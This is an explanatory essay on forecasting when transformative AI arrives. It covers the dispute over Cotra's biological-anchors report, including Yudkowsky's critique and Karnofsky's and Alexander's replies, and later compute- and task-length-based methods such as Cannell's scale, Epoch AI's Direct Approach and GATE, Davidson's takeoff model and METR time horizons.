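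He thinks it would look the same. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and might not fit through the birth canal. A childhood ten times longer would make an animal much more likely to die before reproducing. Natural selection was already acting on millions of individuals over millions of generations, so refining the brain took almost no extra resources. Much of the brain's structure may also exist to make an animal want what helps it reproduce, without making it more capable.

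The reasoning fits Bayes' rule for updating odds:

odds that TAI is near, given a complex brain = prior odds × P(complex brain if TAI is near) ÷ P(complex brain if TAI is far)

If a complex brain is about equally likely in both cases, the fraction is close to 1 and the odds barely change. This is a good answer to people who merely list things the brain does that machines don't, but it gives no reason to expect TAI soon.

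Kokotajlo says that to do better, a sceptic must name a property that TAI needs and that researchers won't soon work out how to achieve once they can train large enough models for long enough. His best candidate is data efficiency, and he makes the sceptic's argument himself, drawing on Cotra. Transformative work includes managing corporations, leading armies and writing papers on AI theory. A system that learned such work much more slowly than a person would make damaging mistakes along the way, and by the time it had learned enough, the world would have changed.

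Researchers might also not achieve efficient learning for decades. As Cotra argued, they have long failed to find it, and an automated search could take many generations, much as evolution did. Larger networks do learn from less data, but if the trend holds, networks a few orders of magnitude larger would still need more data than people do. There is also no reason to think that efficient learning requires a brain-sized network, so if researchers can't achieve it in small networks, they probably won't achieve it in large ones after one more decade.

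Kokotajlo called this a good argument but didn't accept it. He had made up claims that would persuade him if they were true, but he hadn't checked them and thought some were false. He suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that aeroplanes needed a bird's energy efficiency or its control in the air. It turned out that aeroplanes didn't need the efficiency and that control wasn't so hard to achieve.

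The argument is weakest where it assumes that a system must learn a job by doing it. A developer can train one model on records of millions of people's work and then copy it, so even a model that learns slowly might be ready before the job changes. But a model that needs more data also needs more compute, so training TAI could take more than a lifetime's 10^24 FLOP even if TAI doesn't need to be as data-efficient as a person.

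Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence for the milestone. He wanted a wider study of cases where people tried to build something nature had already produced. If flight proved typical of these cases, he would count that as strong evidence for short timelines.

### The parallel with 20 watts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in December 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which is mostly an argument between him and characters who stand for Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AGI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. If matching the brain's use of a resource were a good way to forecast AGI, energy should work as well as computation.

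The energy comparison looks silly because we know how brains and chips use energy. Neurons use it to pump ions across their membranes, and chips use it to switch currents. We don't know how the brain uses its computation or how the first AGI will use its own. Yudkowsky argues that this ignorance gives us no reason to expect the totals to match, because "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". He thinks the computation comparison would look just as silly as the energy one if we knew the details.

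In his view the date depends on when two quantities cross:

compute available in year t ≥ compute required, given what people know in year t

Moravec had a graph of the left side. The right side needs a forecast of knowledge about AI and a rule for converting any level of knowledge into a compute requirement, and nobody has either. The brain gives at most one compute requirement, for a method that engineers don't use. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, you couldn't use it to predict a date without knowing the current minimum.

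Yudkowsky was confident that a mind as capable as a person's could run on fewer operations than the brain uses. Like Byrnes, he argued that fast sequential steps can replace slow parallel ones but not the reverse. He added that precise transistors can imitate noisy synapses with fewer resources than synapses would need to imitate transistors. He also put the brain's computation at about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. That figure is about energy per operation and doesn't show that the brain performs more operations than the task requires, so it supports his conclusion less than the other two points do.

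Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, addressed the comparison with watts. He wrote that he would be interested in a forecast based on power if power behaved as computation does. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review of the dispute, quotes his conditions. AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power, show roughly insect-like abilities at insect-like levels of power, and begin to succeed at vision and speech as its consumption came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. It would also have to be the case that no better measure was available.

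Karnofsky's reply makes the dispute empirical. Yudkowsky is right that an equal amount of compute proves nothing by itself, but compute, unlike a computer's wattage, has a record of predicting AI performance. That record doesn't show how far along the trend human ability lies. Only comparisons with animals bear on that, and they are very rough. For example, Cotra judged DeepMind's StarCraft program about as impressive as a honeybee, which has similar computing power, but Alexander asked what they were supposed to be impressive at.

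Alexander made up a forecast that shows what can go wrong. A Victorian scientist notices that the Moon travels through space and decides that ships will do so once they are as big as the Moon. The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 200 metres long, and the scientist takes the Moon to be 350,000 metres across (a tenth of its real size). If ships double in length every 18 years:

350,000 ÷ 200 = 1,750, or about 10.8 doublings

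1858 + 10.8 × 18 ≈ 2052

That year is Cotra's median, and Alexander chose his inputs to match it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to her, because larger training runs have kept producing better AI, whereas making ships longer doesn't bring them closer to space.

### The record of earlier forecasts

Yudkowsky's other main argument was that such forecasts had failed before. Moravec had estimated the computation needed to run a brain. Someone in about 2006 estimated that evolution had used roughly 10^43 operations to produce one. Cotra then estimated the computation needed to train a brain-sized network. Each later forecaster thought the previous one had just chosen the wrong biological quantity, but Yudkowsky thought any biological quantity would be wrong.

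The record of failed forecasts is weaker than Yudkowsky makes it sound. Moravec's 2010 date was for hardware, as his book shows. None of these earlier forecasts used the computation of a lifetime, so they weren't failures of the lifetime anchor. In the comments, Paul Christiano objected that "never works" means little without another method to compare against. He thought forecasts like Moravec's had done fairly well by that standard, and that Moravec's views were more reasonable than those Yudkowsky held ten years later. The dialogue also mentions Yudkowsky's earlier views. In 1999, as a teenager, he had called 2020 the most realistic estimate for an AI that improves itself beyond human level.

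He also noted that Cotra's date was 30 years away, as Platt's law predicts. This half-serious rule, from the writer Charles Platt, holds that forecasts always put strong AI 30 years in the future. Alexander reports that Matthew Barnett tested the rule on a collection of past forecasts and found that it fitted badly. The fit improved when Barnett dropped every prediction later than 2100, a cut-off he admitted was arbitrary. The median forecast was then 25 years away.

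A suspiciously familiar date is a reason to look for places where the forecaster had a free choice, and Cotra's report has many. But the suspicion applies to her overall median, not to the lifetime anchor, which on her own inputs gave about 2028, only eight years after the report.

### Could a new method make the calculation moot?

Yudkowsky expected the builders of AGI to use computation in some way that Cotra's model didn't describe. Her model allows for algorithmic progress, but he thought a smooth rate of improvement couldn't represent a change of method. For example, he argued that if the compute needed for a task halves every two to three years, researchers limited to 2006 methods should have been able to build a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 program. He found this absurd, because in 2006 researchers had only just begun to train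 networks more than a few layers deep.

Cotra replied in the comments that her definition of the compute required in a given year allows methods to develop beyond those of that year. It assumes a team about the size of AlphaGo's, with a huge budget and the two to five years her question allows. She thought such a team could have matched GPT models a couple of years early with somewhat more compute, and AlphaGo several years early with significantly more, though she wasn't sure of the ratios. She admitted the definition was convoluted, but said it was the best she had managed after about ten hours' thought.

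Her answer makes the claim less absurd, since a team might invent a lot in five years. But it also makes the claim very hard to check. Nobody can give researchers from 2006 an unlimited budget and see what they build, and any estimate of what they would build depends partly on a guess about how quickly they would have had the ideas.

Others defended Cotra with a different account of progress. Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to Open Philanthropy, argued that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few. More compute also helps people find better algorithms, because they can run more experiments. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, asked whether any reasonable amount of extra compute would let a 1960s-style chatbot compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu answered that each algorithm makes good use of compute only up to a point,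 and that new algorithms mostly let performance keep rising beyond that point.

Christiano had evidence from chess that fits this. Modern algorithms could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by much more than a thousandfold, so hardware mattered more by that measure. But algorithms matter far more for 2015-level play, because the programs of 1995 basically can't reach it however much compute they get.

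Kosoy saw that Xu's account supports some of Cotra's anchors more than others. If people soon find a good algorithm for whatever compute they have, they should match the brain once they have as much compute as the brain uses, or earlier if its algorithm isn't the best. That favours the lifetime anchor and its early dates. It gives less support to the neural-network anchors, which Cotra gave most of the weight, because they extrapolate the methods of 2020 to models thousands of times larger, where those methods might have stalled.

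Yudkowsky suggested something similar for readers who insisted on using biology. He wrote that the least compute-intensive way known in 1960 to get AGI from an unlimited computer might have been to rerun evolution, at 10^43 operations. Gradient descent had since brought the requirement about ten orders of magnitude closer to the computation of a single brain, and further discoveries should bring it closer still. On those figures, deep learning still needed nine orders of magnitude more computation than a lifetime's 10^24 FLOP.

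Yudkowsky described this as a way for people to make mostly the same error and get a slightly better answer. One commenter objected that Cotra's framework already did it, but the framework does so only weakly because of the limits she set on algorithmic progress. Under the suggestion, progress would naturally move toward the lifetime total, but the suggestion does not specify how fast progress would get there or whether it would stop there.

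### A bound needs a method that works

Karnofsky's main reply was that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of Cotra's report. As he had explained shortly before in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), he read the report as estimating when one expensive way of building TAI becomes affordable. If a cheaper way exists, someone will probably use it first, so the estimate is a rough latest date for TAI, however it is actually built. Karnofsky agreed that the report had most of the weaknesses critics had pointed out, and thought Cotra mostly agreed too.

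Cotra's report contains this argument. She expected her dates to be too late if someone found another route, and too early if data, testing or regulation held developers back. She was unsure which effect was larger, and treated the result as a central estimate. Karnofsky's reading is therefore a fair account of her reasoning, but she didn't offer the 2050 date purely as a bound.

Yudkowsky had anticipated the reply. A method that needs a lot of compute sets a latest date for human-level AI only if it works, and he suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to human size would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something close to the GPT design was a strong contender, given decades to refine it. Since then, models descended from GPT-3 have gone far beyond GPT-4. Nobody has tested the exact method Yudkowsky described, because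 these models also use other methods, such as large-scale reinforcement learning. But Karnofsky had allowed for refinements, and his expectation has held up much better.

Yudkowsky's position also contained a tension, which he had the Open Philanthropy character point out. He called the estimate uninformative but also said it was too late, which seems to treat it as an upper bound. He conceded that the complaint was partly fair, but said that the method reveals very little about dates and that he expected AGI before 2050 for other reasons. Those two claims are consistent, but the first does not support the second.

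Karnofsky's defence doesn't work for the lifetime anchor. One can at least describe how to use the evolution anchor's compute, by simulating evolution until something intelligent appears. Nobody can describe how to turn 10^24 FLOP into an adult mind, so that total can't set a latest date. It also can't set an earliest date, because a machine might need less computation than a brain. Under Byrnes's assumptions, which supply the missing algorithm, the total would be an upper bound on the compute needed for training, but those assumptions don't help predict when anyone will find the algorithm.

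### A result that rests on a few inputs

The blogger nostalgebraist made a different criticism. He argued that although the model looked elaborate, its result came mainly from assuming that Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computation, would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper, he reasoned, people can eventually afford any amount of it, even enough to simulate evolution. By his figures, about three orders of magnitude of extra compute raised the probability of TAI from 34% to 52%, and about four more raised it to 78%.

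Nostalgebraist was right that a long analysis of biology gave a result that depended heavily on a forecast about chips. That sensitivity isn't a mistake in itself. Cotra spread her probability over some 20 orders of magnitude of compute, so each additional one has to add several percentage points. She also expected prices to level off eventually.

He also criticized how Cotra handled algorithmic progress. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes him pointing out that she had spent less time on it than on any other main input and had based her estimate on one paper about image classifiers. He praised her for disclosing this, but objected that she had "spent time on the wrong things".

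The lifetime anchor has the same problem in a more extreme form. Suppose that Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s covers two standard deviations either side of the middle. The standard deviation for the brain's speed is then one order of magnitude, compared with Cotra's five for the inefficiency factor. If the two errors are independent, their variances add:

5² ÷ (5² + 1²) = 25 ÷ 26 ≈ 96%

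So although the estimate starts from the brain's speed, about 96% of its variance comes from the inefficiency factor. If neuroscientists measured the brain's speed exactly, the combined standard deviation would shrink only from 5.1 orders of magnitude to 5. This is probably the best argument for Yudkowsky's position, although he doesn't make it.

### Alexander's verdict in 2026

In his 2022 review, Alexander was mildly favourable to Cotra's report, writing that it had changed his mind by more than "literally zero". He liked the lifetime anchor more than she did, and tried giving it a 20% weight and dropping the genome anchor. He also assumed faster algorithmic progress, but lower spending, slower economic growth and slower hardware improvement. Together, these changes moved the median date from 2052 to about 2065. He was most impressed by Shulman's argument that new methods appear once enough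 compute is available, and by Christiano's finding that nature usually outperforms human technology by only a few orders of magnitude.

In his 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander says Yudkowsky was wrong to expect a new paradigm to overturn the calculation, because progress has stayed smooth and measurable. But Yudkowsky had also argued that AGI would come before the 2050s, either because deep learning succeeded early or because people would find something better. Alexander thinks this was basically right, and that the first reason was the correct one. He thinks nostalgebraist was wrong about Moore's law but right that the result depended on one or two poorly supported inputs. The input that threw off the forecast was algorithmic progress, which nostalgebraist had mentioned almost in passing.

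Whether there has been a paradigm shift depends on what counts as one. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) points to test-time compute, the extra computation a model uses to reason before it answers. It argues that GPT-5 used at most about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of the recent improvement therefore came from a change that Cotra's model didn't include. Alexander discusses this change but considers it too small to be what Yudkowsky had in mind. A commenter on the rebuttal added that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, which limits how far developers can extend it.

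Yudkowsky set a lower standard than Alexander for what would defeat Cotra's calculation. His example in the dialogue is better mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each input. He calls that a relatively small paradigm shift, well within deep learning, and says even this would be enough if it halved the compute required more often than every two years. On the figures Alexander uses, algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year, which halves the compute required in less than eight months, much faster than Yudkowsky required. But the gain came from many improvements, and Cotra's model works well with the corrected rate, which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's view that the whole calculation should be thrown out.

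Alexander also defends the model by arguing that its highest and lowest anchors cancel out, leaving a plausible one in the middle. The rebuttal compares this to an economist who allows a 10% chance that the Second Coming ends all economic activity and a 10% chance that aliens multiply it enormously. The two might cancel, but a government would have good reason to distrust the rest of the forecast. This is a fair warning about the judgement behind the weights, but it doesn't refute the middle anchor, which has its own supporting evidence. The cancellation also doesn't show that the highest and lowest anchors were sound.

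According to the rebuttal, Yudkowsky was right about dates and Cotra was wrong. Alexander agrees that her median now looks about 20 years too late, but he is comparing it with other people's current forecasts, not with the arrival of TAI. Yudkowsky also took a smaller risk of being wrong, because he declined to name a median year and said only that his behaviour implied one well before 2050. Alexander found one statement that was more definite, a bet at even odds on 2030, which he described as not entirely serious.

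## 2022 to 2026: Other ways to estimate the compute required

Nearly all the uncertainty in the lifetime anchor comes from the inefficiency factor, and there is little evidence for any particular value. Later forecasters tried to make estimates without this factor. Some compared AI systems with many species instead of only with people, and others extrapolated from the performance of AI systems alone.

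### Cannell's scale for brains and machines

In 2022 Jacob Cannell, who had argued since 2015 that the brain is a general-purpose learning machine, proposed that a learner's capability depends mainly on the compute it uses while learning:

P = C × T

C is the number of operations per cycle and T is the number of cycles. P is the training compute for an AI system, or the computation an animal's brain performs before the animal matures. Cannell applied the rule only to designs that learn flexibly and efficiently and have enough memory for their data.

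This amounts to a lifetime anchor for every species. Its advantage is that people can test it long before anyone trains a transformative model, for example by checking whether systems trained with as much compute as a bee's brain uses in its lifetime have roughly a bee's abilities.

For most animals, Cannell multiplied the number of synapses by 100 operations per second and by the time to maturity:

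Honey bee: 10^9 synapses × 100 per second × 10^6 seconds = 10^17 operations

Raven: 2 × 10^12 synapses × 100 per second × 10^8 seconds = 2 × 10^22 operations

For AI systems he mostly used published estimates of training compute. These are some of his results:

| System | Compute while learning | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 10^11 | Those of a roundworm |
| DQN, DeepMind's Atari player | 4 × 10^15 | Atari games |
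| Honey bee | 10^17 | Controlling a body in varied surroundings |
| AlexNet | 5 × 10^17 | Classifying pictures |
| Lizard | 10^19 | Controlling a body in varied surroundings |
| AlphaGo | 5 × 10^20 | Professional-level Go |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 | Ambush, play, curiosity |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 | Tools, plans, recognising itself |
| VPT, OpenAI's Minecraft player | 5 × 10^22 | Minecraft |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | Many language tasks |
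| Human | 10^25 | General intelligence |

Testing the rule requires a ranking by intelligence that doesn't depend on compute. Cannell asked readers to imagine a committee of experts drawing one up, but he made the ranking himself. Before calculating anything, he chose 17 examples "semi-randomly", guided by their importance: six whole brains, two brain regions and nine AI systems. He thought the order of the six brains was obvious. He compared vision models with the visual cortex and language models with the brain's language areas, which at least perform similar tasks.

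The game-playing systems were harder to match with animals. Cannell suspected that most people would put DQN near a honey bee or a lizard, and VPT near a cat. DQN used 25 times less compute than a bee, and VPT used 25 times more than a cat. Those gaps are fairly small on a scale that covers 14 orders of magnitude, but the choice of animals rests on one person's guess.

Cannell then extrapolated the growth of the largest training runs. He estimated that AI should have matched honey bees between 2012 and 2016 and ravens between 2016 and 2024, and that it should match humans between 2026 and 2032. He gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2032. He didn't expect anyone to reach AGI just by enlarging existing models. He thought new algorithms might be necessary, but that ideas were easier to come by than the hardware needed to test them.

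His human figure is ten times Cotra's because he counted idle synapses. He put the average firing rate at about one spike per second, which gives 10^14 signals per second across the brain. He then multiplied by about 100, because today's neural networks do the arithmetic for idle connections too. Without that factor, a human lifetime comes to 10^23 operations, a third of GPT-3's training compute. The animals would rank in the same order with either figure, so their order can't be used to tell where the AI systems belong among them.

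The AI systems that used more compute also generally came later and had better algorithms, and seventeen examples are too few to separate the effects of the two. Cannell included one example of compute used without learning. He estimated that mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum had used the equivalent of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, or 5,000 human lifetimes of computation, and produced no intelligence. The rule therefore depends heavily on its condition that the algorithm is good, which is also where Cotra and Byrnes disagree.

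Whales are a problem for the rule. The long-finned pilot whale has more than twice as many neurons in its cortex as a person, and possibly more synapses in total, but it matures about 50% faster, so its P is at least close to a human's. Cannell attributed the difference in ability to the whale's poorer surroundings and to human language, which lets each person learn from earlier generations. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the rule depend on data quality, which it was supposed to mostly ignore.

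One commenter wanted a direct test of the claim that AI had already reached the level of animals, such as training a network to recognise images as well as a cat's visual cortex does. The commenter was 80% confident that the network would not outperform the animal if the test allowed for animals' flexibility. Someone replied that networks already recognised images as well as people did. The two were using different standards, and without an agreed standard, comparisons with animals can't provide much support for a predicted date for human-level AI.

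### The Direct Approach: how long can a model pass for a person?

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the compute required without using the brain. Its method, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, assumes that if an expert can't tell a model's work from a skilled person's, the model is at least as competent as that person. It then uses scaling laws to estimate how much training a model would need for the expert to be unable to tell the difference.

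They measure this by "k-performance", the average amount of output a judge needs to see before reliably telling the model from a human expert. Suppose a chess grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program's play from another grandmaster's. Most games end sooner, so the program can probably play a whole game without the judge noticing that it isn't a grandmaster, and it should be about as good as one.

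For language, they start from a scaling law that DeepMind researchers published with Chinchilla in 2022:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss a perfect model would still have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The other two terms add up to the difference between the model's loss and E.

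That gap is also the average evidence that each token gives an ideal judge, measured as a natural logarithm of the odds. A judge who starts at even odds and wants 90% confidence has to reach odds of 9 to 1, and the logarithm of 9 is 2.2. Since the judge will reach the wrong conclusion one time in ten, the average net evidence at the end is:

0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2 = 1.76

People notice much less than an ideal judge does, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply by a slowdown factor:

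k = slowdown × 1.76 ÷ (L − E)

In an interactive model based on this method, Epoch AI took scientific research as the task that would make AI transformative. An internal poll produced a range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for the k-performance required, and a median slowdown of 53. The middle of the token range, in orders of magnitude, is about 21,000. The gap must then be:

L − E = 53 × 1.76 ÷ 21,000 = 0.0044

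With Epoch AI's central values for the constants, the model's size and data have to satisfy:

306 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28 = 0.0044

Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. The cheapest combination is 1.8 × 10^15 parameters and 4.7 × 10^18 tokens, so the requirement is:

6 × (1.8 × 10^15) × (4.7 × 10^18) ≈ 5 × 10^34 FLOP

By the same formula, Chinchilla's 6 × 10^23 FLOP gives a k-performance of about 440 tokens, or roughly a page.

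Epoch AI treats the result as a soft upper bound, because there may be cheaper ways to automate good reasoning than imitating people's writing. To turn the bound into a central estimate, it reduced the distance from 10^25 FLOP, about the largest training run of 2023, to five sevenths of its original length in orders of magnitude:

25 + (5 ÷ 7) × (34.7 − 25) = 31.9

That brings the example down to about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms. Epoch AI also lowered the probability that TAI requires near 10^25 FLOP, since a training run of that size had not produced it. After adding projections of spending, hardware and algorithms, it estimated a 57% chance of TAI by 2030 and a median arrival year of 2029.

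The weakness of the method is how strongly the answer depends on the two polled numbers. The gap shrinks very slowly as compute grows, so a tenfold change in either number moves the requirement by 6.5 orders of magnitude. These are the results before the five-sevenths adjustment:

| Tokens needed to detect the model | Slowdown | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 53 | 10^28 FLOP |
| 21,000 | 290 | 8 × 10^29 FLOP |
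| 21,000 | 53 | 5 × 10^34 FLOP |
| 21,000 | 10 | 3 × 10^39 FLOP |
| 222,000 | 53 | 2 × 10^41 FLOP |

The spread is as wide as the one between Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors, but unlike hers, it could shrink with experiments. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed showing volunteers a text one word at a time, paying them to decide quickly and accurately whether a person wrote it, and comparing their performance with an ideal judge's. They also suggested using the method to calculate the compute needed to master noughts and crosses, chess and Go, and checking the results against the compute that successful programs had used. As of 2023, nobody had run these tests.

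Using the slowdown factor also assumes that the mistakes human judges miss don't matter. Epoch AI puts the average scientific paper at about 5,600 tokens. With a gap of 0.0044 per token, one paper contains about 25 units of evidence, enough to give an ideal judge odds of tens of billions to one. A human judge with a slowdown of 53 gets about half a unit and remains close to undecided. This is harmless if the missed clues are punctuation habits, but if they are subtle errors of reasoning, the model could fool its readers and still be a poor scientist.

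But a model can be very capable without resembling a person. A Go program can win with moves that no human would play. Developers now also train models by rewarding correct answers, which doesn't require imitating anyone. So the estimate is better as an upper bound than as a forecast, and even the bound assumes that a scaling law fitted to internet text holds for another 11 orders of magnitude.

The eight orders of magnitude between 10^32 FLOP and a human lifetime of computation aren't evidence against Byrnes's view. A child learns to reason without learning to reproduce the statistics of everyone's writing, and the Direct Approach calculates only how much compute deep learning would need to reproduce them.

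### Davidson's range from partial to full automation

Cotra and Epoch AI both compare the available compute with a single threshold. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2023) used a range instead, because AI that can do a fifth of people's work would already change how fast AI improves. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

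Davidson kept Cotra's distribution for the compute required. His best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, training an AI to perform all cognitive tasks would take 10^36 FLOP and training one to perform 20% of them would take 10^32. Between 20% and 100%, the requirement rises gradually.

The gap of four orders of magnitude is a compromise between very different kinds of evidence. GPT-3 used about 300 times the compute of GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that getting from 20% of tasks to 100% might take two more improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude. If 20% of tasks need only a few seconds of thought per data point and the rest need months, the gap would be more than five orders of magnitude.

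Brain size suggests a smaller gap. People with brains 10% larger score about five IQ points higher on average. A tenfold increase in size is about 24 successive increases of 10%, which gives 120 points by what Davidson called "extrapolating heroically". He thought that would cover the whole gap. A neural network ten times larger needs about 100 times the training compute, which makes the gap two orders of magnitude. A brain ten times larger that learns over a lifetime of the same length needs ten times the compute, which makes it one order of magnitude. Both calculations assume that intelligence is a single quantity. AI may do some jobs easily and others badly, in which case the gap would be larger.

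Effective compute grows through better algorithms, cheaper computation and higher spending. Developers can cover about one order of magnitude quickly by using a larger share of the world's chips for one training run. Davidson expected the other three orders of magnitude to take about eight years without help from AI, at 0.4 a year. His full model adds delays, which lengthen this to 12 years, and then assumes that AI does part of the research, which shortens it to five.

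Davidson calculates that if AI does a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which multiplies output by at least 1 ÷ (1 − x). Very large numbers of AI workers raise output further, until the tasks that only people can do limit it. Under his best guess for how severe that bottleneck is, output is multiplied by at most 1 ÷ (1 − x)^3. Automating half the tasks of AI research would therefore make it between two and eight times as productive.

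When Davidson varied all the inputs together, the median time for AI to go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks was three years. In a tenth of the simulations, this took less than about ten months, and in another tenth it took more than 12 years. The median date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than in Cotra's framework with the same training requirements. The difference comes partly from higher spending and partly from AI's contribution to research.

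Some evidence for that contribution now comes from a November 2026 investigation of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration. By Davidson's formula, a doubling would mean that AI does between 21% and 50% of the research tasks. This conversion is rough because it attributes the whole doubling to AI and assumes that progress is proportional to research output.

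The feedback Davidson added thus seems real, but the model still starts from Cotra's distribution. If the lifetime anchor's 10^27 FLOP were correct, the gap could be at most 2.5 orders of magnitude, because developers had already completed a training run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Davidson estimated that human investment alone could cross a gap of two orders of magnitude in two or three years. A low compute requirement therefore makes TAI arrive sooner and shortens the warning from partial automation.

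He left out data, training environments, and most delays in putting AI to use. He also assumed that developers reach AGI by improving existing methods, not by discovering a new kind of algorithm. The model can represent Byrnes's scenario only if someone sets the requirement to a very low value by hand.

### How GATE uses the same requirement

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) includes a similar calculation in a model of the whole economy, in which people choose how much to invest in chips, research and everything else. It assumes that automating all tasks would require 10^36.5 FLOP of effective compute, a figure taken from Cotra, with a range of 10^33 to 10^41.

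The share of tasks that AI can do starts at 10%. It stays there until effective compute reaches a lower threshold, and then rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The position of that threshold depends on the distance from the largest training run at the start of 2025, which Epoch AI put at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, to full automation. That distance is 10.8 orders of magnitude, and by default the rise occupies the last 55% of it:

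36.5 − 0.55 × 10.8 ≈ 30.6

share automated = 0.1 + 0.9 × (log₁₀ of effective compute − 30.6) ÷ (36.5 − 30.6)

At 10^33.5 FLOP, for example, AI can do about 54% of tasks. Using more compute to run a model can make up for using less to train it. By default, two extra orders of magnitude of running compute replace one of training compute, up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute. So a training run of about 10^28 FLOP could make the first new tasks automatable, if developers were willing to spend heavily on running the model.

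Two of these choices probably make the requirement too high. First, Cotra's figures refer to 2020 algorithms, but *GATE* measures effective compute relative to 2025 algorithms and seems to use her figure unchanged. Epoch AI cites algorithmic progress of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year for language and vision models. At that rate, five years of progress would lower her figure by two orders of magnitude, to about 10^34.5. Second, the default keeps automation at its 2025 level until effective compute has grown more than 70,000 times. That is hard to reconcile with METR's findings at Anthropic, unless AI research is much easier to automate than other work.

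The model also uses the lifetime estimate as evidence of how much algorithms could improve. If a brain learns with 10^24 FLOP and present methods would need 10^36, algorithms could improve by 12 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI considered this alongside other evidence, such as the last decade's progress, and settled on a far lower limit for improvement within deep learning. It gives the default limit as a factor of 10^4 in one place and 10^5 in another, and the top of its range is 10^8. An improvement of 10^8 would lower the requirement to 10^28.5 FLOP, so within these ranges, research could not produce a machine that learns with as little compute as a child.

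### Extrapolating the length of tasks

Forecasters can also measure what AI systems can do and extend the trend, without estimating the compute required. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert takes to complete it, not the time the model takes.

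According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR gives each model a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs it about eight times on each. People also do the tasks, to establish how long they take. METR then fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. There is also an 80% horizon, which is much shorter.

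Horizons have risen steeply. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and three hours for GPT-5. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview had reached roughly 16 hours by May, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

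METR (2026) revised its tasks in January and found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Each rate implies a different date for a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, that takes 7.4 doublings. A rough conversion into compute is also possible, by assuming that effective compute keeps growing about 10.7 times a year, the rate Alexander used in his retrospective:

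| Period of the trend | Doubling time | One-year tasks | Effective compute, relative to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | Late 2027 | 70 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | Autumn 2028 | 500 times |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | Early 2030 | 12,000 times |

The last column shows how much these forecasts still depend on compute. If spending on chips stopped growing, the horizon would probably grow more slowly. The conversion is crude, because the trend also reflects longer reasoning and other changes that don't show up as training compute. Even so, two to four orders of magnitude is far less than the distance that remains in *GATE*, partly because year-long software tasks are a less demanding target than all the work in the economy.

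Forecasts based on task length require estimating how long a task TAI must be able to complete, instead of how much compute it needs. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, combines the two approaches. It uses METR's trend to set the effective compute needed for fully automated coding, then models how AI speeds up further research. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. METR's estimate for Anthropic has since weakened the case for that assumption, and Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule.

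The measurements at the top of the scale are poor. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from five to 66 hours, a range equal to 16 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 131 days. Lee explains that the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left few that could show its limit. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the January set that take people eight hours or more, and had estimated the others.

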